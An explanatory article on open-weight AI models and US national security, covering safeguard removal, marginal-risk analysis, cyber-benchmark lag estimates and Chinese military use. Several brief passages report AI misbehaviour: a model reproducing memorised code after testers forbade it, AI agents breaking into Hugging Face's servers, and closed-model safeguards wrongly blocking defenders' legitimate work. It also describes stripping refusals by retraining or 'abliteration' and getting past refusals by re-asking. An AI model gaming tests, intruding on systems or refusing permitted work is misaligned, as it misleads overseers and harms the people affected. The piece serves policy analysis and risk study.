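# Open-weight AI models and US national security: benefits, risks and policy under deep uncertainty

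## What open-weight models are and why their release is a security question

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known AI products, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, instead run on computers that the companies control, and customers use them over the internet. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the effects of publishing powerful models' parameters. Officials, companies and researchers have argued ever since over whether such releases make the United States more or less secure. The argument intensified in 2026, as Chinese companies came to publish most of the capable open-weight models and American firms built products on them.

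### Weights, safeguards and degrees of openness

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. It consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, the computer converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. During training, the developer feeds in text, up to trillions of word fragments called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy.

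Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to make them refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. As a second safeguard, developers run filters, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it remains in the model when the weights are published, but a filter works only while whoever runs the model leaves it switched on.

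The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users hosted access through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The provider can log what users do, refuse their requests or close their accounts. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but it happens on servers they control.

People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its full code and a licence that lets anyone change and redistribute it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains that the equivalent for a model would include information about the training data and the code that produced the weights from it. Most developers who publish weights keep both private. Meta's Llama models, which many people call open source, come with restrictive licence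 terms and only the code needed to run them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* described the Chinese Kimi models as both open-weight and open source, but their developer calls the newest one "open-weight" and releases it under the company's own licence.

The distinction matters for security because someone who holds only the weights can use and change a model but cannot inspect what went into its training. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adds in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that openness generally makes ordinary software safer because many people review the code, whereas open weights let users remove the guardrails. This contrast is slightly overstated, since outsiders also find flaws in open-weight models that the developer missed. But it holds for deliberate misuse, because a repair only helps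 users who want it, and a criminal can keep the unrepaired version.

### What changes when the weights are public

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department's adviser on communications policy, produced the study that President Biden ordered. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) traces most of the benefits and dangers of publishing model weights to three changes.

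Anyone can now alter the model. Speakers of a minority language can fine-tune it on their own texts, and a law firm or a hospital can adapt it to draft contracts or take medical notes. Security researchers have built tools for detecting intrusions this way. Users can also remove the safeguards, either by retraining the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing or by "abliteration", which removes the model's tendency to refuse. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that word, according to CBS News. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimated that removing the safeguards from one of the strongest Chinese models costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

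Users can "jailbreak" closed models with prompts, but the provider can spot the trick and block it for everybody at once. Developers of open-weight models have to build in protections before release. The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can reveal less once its refusals are removed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, then fine-tuned them for harmful uses as a test and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is unclear how long such protection lasts against a patient attacker, and other researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining.

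Once a developer publishes a model, it also loses the ability to monitor the model's use or recall it. Hugging Face can delete a file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Flaws discovered later remain in every copy that its owner does not replace. A developer that hosts its model can cut off users who misuse it. For example, when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts and reported them.

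Yet a provider that can cut off criminals can also cut off legitimate users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, points out that hosted access can also concentrate power in the provider, expose users' prompts and exclude people through price or eligibility rules. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading closed models for reverse engineering. The safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models instead. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that safeguards can hinder defenders when they can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

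Finally, users can run the model on machines they choose, whether an office computer or rented capacity in a data centre. A bank or hospital can therefore analyse confidential records without sending them to the developer. The developer also can't see when a criminal asks the model for malicious code. NTIA noted that this privacy is limited because large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which are still subject to legal orders.

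### Kimi K3: free to download, expensive to run

That limit now applies to the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open model before it. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI.

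Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, with most of its network divided into 896 blocks, of which it uses only 16 for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, about 104 billion parameters are active at any moment, less than 4 per cent of the total. This reduces the computation the model requires but barely reduces the memory it needs, because the next token may use a different 16 blocks, so the whole model has to stay in fast memory. In the compressed format Moonshot distributes, which uses roughly four bits per weight, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

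Sixty-four chips is the recommendation for efficient service, but K3 can run on fewer. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, with several machines for real traffic. That is still data-centre equipment, but people who accept slower output can use less. InfoQ (2025) reported that the engineer Awni Hannun ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1 trillion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is slow for a business but fast enough for one person. K3 is nearly three times as large, so the same approach would take more machines. Many smaller open-weight models already fit on a personal device.

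Hardware therefore limits who can benefit from a release. A government, a cloud company or a large bank can run Kimi K3 on the day the files appear. A lone hacker would have to rent the chips, accept slow answers or choose a smaller model. Commey so counts an actor as having access to such a release only once it has both the files and whatever else it needs to use them. This barrier is weakest against the actors American officials may fear most, since a rival state's army can get data-centre chips more easily than a criminal can, even under export controls.

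### What national security covers here

President Biden's order defined a "dual-use" foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

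The first two concern attacks, possibly by criminals or terrorists who could not build a model themselves. Rival states are a separate worry. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that foreign governments could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, perhaps substantially. A government subject to American limits on chip sales would benefit from computing power that it could not buy.

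Other security interests favour publishing model weights, or at least complicate the case against it. Defenders of American networks need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and some of them cannot send their code or data to an outside provider. Microsoft (2026), which has a commercial stake in the question, argued in an open letter that American leadership depends less on any single model than on an open ecosystem that spreads AI through every sector. Economic leadership is a security interest if one accepts that military strength rests on the wider economy and that allies will lean towards the country whose technology they use. NTIA's study also covered economic competition.

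Dependence on foreign suppliers is the newest concern. The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models with cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The committee argued that models are harder to trace than hardware, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. The comparison is imperfect because a telecoms supplier keeps servicing its equipment, whereas a downloaded model needs no further contact with its maker. The risk lies in how the model behaves and whether the next version will be available on the same terms.

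A single release can affect all of these interests at once. If an American company published the weights of a strong model, a foreign intelligence service and a hospital's security team could both use it, and a start-up might choose it over a Chinese model. Security is a reason both for and against release, so the dispute is not simply between safety and profit.

### The field in late 2026

Today's best open-weight models come mostly from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. OpenAI, Meta and Google publish the weights of some models, but American companies keep their strongest models closed, and those models remain some months ahead. Moonshot acknowledged at launch that Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

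China may restrict some future open-weight releases. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on advanced AI. The targets include models with at least 2 trillion parameters that developers trained on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3 exceeds that size. The draft would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, so its effect on future releases depends on the final wording. The public consultation ran until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

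### Two questions that people confuse

Public debate often conflates whether American developers should publish their weights with what the United States should do about weights that others publish abroad. But the US government has very different powers over each.

American developers are subject to US law, so before they release a model's weights, the government could forbid publication, delay it, require tests first or fund the release. NTIA observed that any restriction works best on models whose weights are not yet public, since nobody can "un-release" the others. The United States has no such control over the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek. It can decide which models its agencies and contractors run, press companies to disclose which models their products use, and prepare its networks for attackers who already have the weights.

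Worry about Chinese models easily turns into hostility to open weights in general. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to that step in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, but grants that the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure deserves debate. The two chairmen behind the House report urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and called for American alternatives in the same report. These positions are consistent because the objection is to the supplier rather than to open weights.

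The availability of Chinese weights is not a sufficient reason to publish American ones. An American company might hold a model far stronger than any that a foreign developer has released, and publishing it would give attackers something they could not download elsewhere. Hedlin argues that an American ban would worsen the risks by leaving the field to China, and he is right that a ban would not delete the copies people already have. How much the United States can achieve by withholding a model depends on how close the released foreign models are to it in capability.

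## How much a release adds: marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

A published model makes an attacker more dangerous only if it offers something the attacker could not already get. Analysts call this added danger marginal risk. In NTIA's 2024 study, an open-weight model adds marginal risk only if it poses more risk than closed models, more than other technology such as search engines, and more than weights already in circulation. A model that writes convincing scam emails meets none of these conditions, because closed chatbots, web templates and older downloadable models do the same job.

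NTIA used the comparison so that officials would not restrict open-weight models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An analyst first specifies who would misuse the model, how, and against whom, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and which defences already limit it. Next, the analyst uses evidence on open models to show how much risk they add despite those defences. A model may write scam emails faster, for example, but mail providers also filter messages by sender and links, so faster writing need not mean more victims. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer. The paper applies this procedure to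 earlier studies of misuse and finds that researchers who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps. It also concludes that the research could not yet show how much risk open models added.

The evidence is now better for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports testing done for Anthropic, found that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build end-to-end exploits, turning a software flaw into a working attack without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April 2026, but the company gave it only to selected defenders. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 therefore gave the public an ability that closed-model developers had withheld,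 even though a closed model had it first.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but a separate test also suggests that GLM-5.3 could do more than the open-weight models already available. Irregular, a security research company, set the model 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the strongest result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Comparing the model with other technology is harder, because criminals can already buy exploits or hire people who write them.

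Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that a release adds much risk. He had argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, security incidents would have risen as existing trends accelerated, but without a step change in risk. He pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and wondered whether "fine" had been the right word for what was coming. A month without visible change is weak evidence in either direction, because attackers need time to build a model into their operations and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

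### A baseline that rises with every release

Even with good evidence, marginal risk assessment has a weakness. Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes part of what attackers already have, so the next developer measures its own release against a higher baseline.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one over successive releases. Suppose that each of ten releases raises some risk, such as the yearly chance of a serious attack on a hospital network, by 5 per cent over its level just before. The increases multiply, so the risk ends up 63 per cent above where it began (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A rule that permitted any release adding less than 10 per cent would have allowed all ten, and after fifteen such releases the risk would have doubled.

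Fixing the baseline's date would work better than dropping the comparison. Without a baseline, a regulator would blame a release for everything its users did, including what they would have done with a search engine, and could not tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. If it measured every release against the risk at the start of 2026, it would see the whole 63 per cent build up and could set a ceiling in advance.

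How much the cumulative figure matters depends on who is deciding. If one developer withholds its model and the other nine release theirs, the final risk will be only about 5 per cent lower, or no lower if the next release can do everything the withheld one could. A government with power over all ten developers could prevent the full 63 per cent increase. The United States is in between, with power over only some of them. If three of the ten releases came from American companies, blocking all three would still leave the risk 41 per cent above its starting point. These figures also assume that defences don't improve, but they do, and defenders can use the published models too.

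### Measuring the lag

A release also changes when attackers obtain an ability. Closed models lead open-weight ones by months, which defenders can use to prepare. NTIA called that interval the "policymaking runway". Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be one reason the lag is short.

Researchers measure the lag by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one, and counting the months between the two release dates. A gap in scores is a different measure. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart. Developers might need anywhere from a month to most of a year to close such a gap, depending on how fast scores are rising.

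The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, relies mainly on 70 separate tasks in areas such as exploiting software flaws and cryptography. Eighteen are within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

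AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. Together, the tests put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

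The older ability may also come at a much lower price. At advertised rates, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, so it is fairer to compare costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on this measure, against 28 cents for V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so the true costs may differ. Still, an attacker who can make about 45 attempts for the price of one gains something from the release, even if the ability is five months old.

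In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has measured the lag across several subjects at once. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

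1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. Fitting the abilities and difficulties to all the recorded answers puts every model on a single scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. V4 Pro most closely matched GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

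Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index and has published several comparisons. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Another Epoch page compares Chinese models, open or closed, with American ones since 2023. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index restricted to hacking. The table shows these results alongside the AISI and CAISI figures. In CAISI's rows, each lag for GLM-5.2 is the number of months between its release and that of the closed model CAISI matched it with.

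| Source | Models | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, 70 tasks | 4 and 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects tested | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| The Straits Times, citing the US government | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
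| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by half a year. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind closed models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. On GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. A developer can choose which benchmarks to report, and public questions may be in a model's training data. CAISI guarded against the first problem by committing to its list of tests before it had any results, and against the second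 by including unpublished tests.

Irregular saw a related problem in GLM-5.3, which reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. A score based only on correct answers would have overstated the model's ability and understated its lag behind closed models.

The lag also depends on the subject, but sources disagree on how. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed models in hacking than in general ability, whereas Epoch's figures show open-weight models further behind in hacking. Timing may explain part of this disagreement. Epoch's general average covers models up to May 2026, while its hacking figure is for GLM-5.3, which came out in August, after Mythos Preview had made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. But even the two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking differ by two or three months. Anthropic's tests support the shorter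 estimate, because GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview, about four months older, in 14 per cent.

Epoch's seven-month average is compatible with its four-month one because the seven-month figure goes back to 2023 and measures the gap between countries. That gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, so an official who planned around the average would at times have been wrong by half a year.

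It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but Edwards and Emberson found a slightly larger gap than the three months Epoch had reported in October 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cited earlier estimates of six to twelve months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months from outside data. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the recent estimates, but none is precise enough to show a change of a month or two.

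These figures measure what models can do, not what an attacker can get them to do. When UK and US testers compare models on hacking, they switch off the closed models' safeguards to see their full ability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Open-weight models offer no such protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again. An open-weight model that is four months behind in ability may therefore be the first with that ability that a criminal can use freely. The lag also differs between attackers, because some can steal or rent models that others have to wait for.

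### Checking the estimate against "The Last Ones"

Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should have done the same between August and November.

It happened sooner. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten runs. Moonshot released the weights by the end of July, so an open-weight model had matched the April milestone in less than four months.

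Kimi K3 may not have matched the April model. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, the best of which completed the range in six or seven runs out of ten. If the milestone is completing the range most of the time, Kimi K3 did not reach it. The agencies also tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The strongest closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

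For someone with many targets, an occasional success may be enough. If the true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But a single success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 40 per cent. "The Last Ones" is also forgiving. Nobody defends the network, its designers built a route through it, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. At a real company, nine failed attempts might alert its defenders before the tenth. The agencies concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

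GLM-5.3's exploit results arrived in August and September, within the predicted window. The estimate was therefore fairly accurate, and where it was wrong, open-weight models came earlier than expected.

### The same sum for "Zero Energy"

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted route to compromise. Two OpenAI models found routes of their own. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished; an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

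Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429.

A setup error made the test easier by starting the models with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A real attacker would have to break in first and then avoid or outrun any security staff who were watching. Even so, the models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which leaves little doubt that they could succeed from that starting point.

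An open-weight model might do the same between April and July 2027, four to seven months after December 2026. That window is less certain than the one for "The Last Ones". AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that began with Mythos Preview, and the Astra models have gone well beyond it. GLM-5.2 also trailed most on long attacks, and Kimi K3 trailed even GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved "Zero Energy". With Epoch's full range of 4 to 14 months, the window would stretch to February 2028.

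There are also reasons to expect it earlier. The lag studies count from a model's release, and GPT-6 Astra was already public when AISI announced the result, so counting from its release would move the window forward. If Kimi K3's pace were repeated, the first success would come in March 2027, and one success in ten runs would count. AISI's own forecast also underestimated the models. Defenders who wait until the middle of the window to begin repairs could therefore be too late.

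## How open weights reach rival states and their armed forces

A rival state can benefit from an American open-weight model without using it in an attack. It can download the model instead of training its own, study it to learn how American developers work, and build it directly into military systems. China is the main concern, but it has more models of its own than any other rival, so analysts disagree about how much an American release would help it.

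### From published files to military use

A state that downloads a model's weights skips training, the most expensive step in making it. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that companies could then spend the savings on products, and governments could spend them on educating engineers or on other technologies. A state that already has an equally good model saves nothing, but one that could never have afforded the training gains a new ability.

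Engineers can also learn a model's architecture from its files, and the paper that often accompanies a release explains some of the training. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to train models of similar performance. The laboratories keep that knowledge even if Meta never releases another model.

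An army can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own material, such as intelligence reports or staff manuals. It can then run the tuned model on a classified network, or on a vehicle whose radio link an enemy is jamming. The developer sees none of this. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through hosted access, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights. NTIA also concluded from the episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Hosted access lets a developer stop the state users it detects, but nobody knows how many it misses.

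### Which part of the chip controls survives

In September 2022 the Commerce Department banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, two of the main chips for AI. The controls aim to limit the computing power available for advanced models, including military ones. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips at a time, but they are needed for as long as people use the model, and more users require more chips.

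Published weights give the recipient a model it may not have had the chips to train, but it still needs chips to run the model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt on its simulated networks, so an intelligence service making thousands of such attempts would need a great deal of hardware even if the model was free. It would also need chips to train a better model, and until it had them, it would depend on whatever others chose to publish.

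Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, still want American chips. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese patents, tenders and papers, and found that over two years the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not tell whether the researchers had obtained the Nvidia chips before the US export ban. But in November 2026 a commission that advises Congress on China concluded that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's remained inferior, according to Τα Νέα's *Κίνα* (2026). Nvidia, which has an interest in looser export controls, told Reuters that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for all its military uses.

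Nvidia's argument is more plausible for small models. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and support targeting decisions after losing its communications. A drone carries little computing hardware, so a ban on data-centre chips hardly affects the drone once someone has trained the model.

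China's own chip industry is also growing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. Chan (2026) argued that export controls had slowed Chinese developers in the short run but pushed China to build a supply chain that could withstand them. If he is right, chip supply will become less of a limit on running models in China, whatever American developers publish.

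### From Llama to DeepSeek

The best-known military use of an American open-weight model is ChatBIT, an intelligence tool described in a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Reuters reported on the paper that November, in a story Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model, on 100,000 military dialogue records. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. In another paper, two researchers at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

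Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them on people who already had the weights. It called the PLA's use unauthorised, and dismissed a "single, and outdated" model as irrelevant beside China's spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice-president, doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much when developers train models on trillions of tokens. That comparison is misleading, because developers use trillions of tokens to train a model from scratch, and ChatBIT's makers started with one Meta had already trained. A better reason for doubt is that Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

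By 2025 the models in the public record were mostly Chinese. In February the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek, a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company that builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors, so neither the model nor the main chips in such a system are American.

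PLA specialists have doubts about DeepSeek too. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who thought its R1 model was too large for small unmanned vehicles, and defence institutes that complained of uneven response times and tests on too few samples. But researchers at Xian Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

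The House committees' joint report of November 2026 added several procurement notices, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarised. A notice from October 2024 was for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. In January 2026 the military sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. The notices record only requests, and the committees cited no live operation involving DeepSeek.

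### Does China need American weights?

Opponents of restrictions can point to this history as evidence that withholding American weights would not hold China back. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly argues that a halt to American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would send other countries to Chinese models. The PLA also has reason to prefer domestic models, because Beijing wants to depend less on Western technology, a goal it calls "algorithmic sovereignty".

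The PLA could choose only among the models on offer, and by 2026 the best open-weight ones were mostly Chinese. Its purchases therefore don't show what it would do with a much better American model. Another Llama that only matched Qwen would give the PLA almost nothing. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, the PLA would get a model far better at hacking than Kimi K3, and Chinese developers could build on it. Judging by the recent lag, China might reach the same ability within a year without the release, so the release might speed it up by only months. Those months could matter a great deal in a war, but much less in peacetime.

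China might also steal the weights. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made this case to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood 2026). His clearest example is a former Google engineer, convicted by a jury that January, who took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, not model weights. Mahmood's claim that foreign states regularly steal leading models' weights rests on the beliefs of unnamed insiders. Even if the claim is true, publishing a model gives it to every state at once, while a thief has reason to keep a stolen model to itself.

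### Distillation and the 2026 allegations

A rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers send a strong "teacher" model many prompts, collect its answers and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The method is legal and common, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

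When the teacher's weights are available, the developers can adjust the student at each point in a text to reduce

−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the words. The quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can read off every p(w). A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word that the teacher picked, so p is 1 for that word and 0 for all the others, and the student learns less from each example. Publishing a model's weights therefore makes it easier to distil, and leaves no account for the developer to close.

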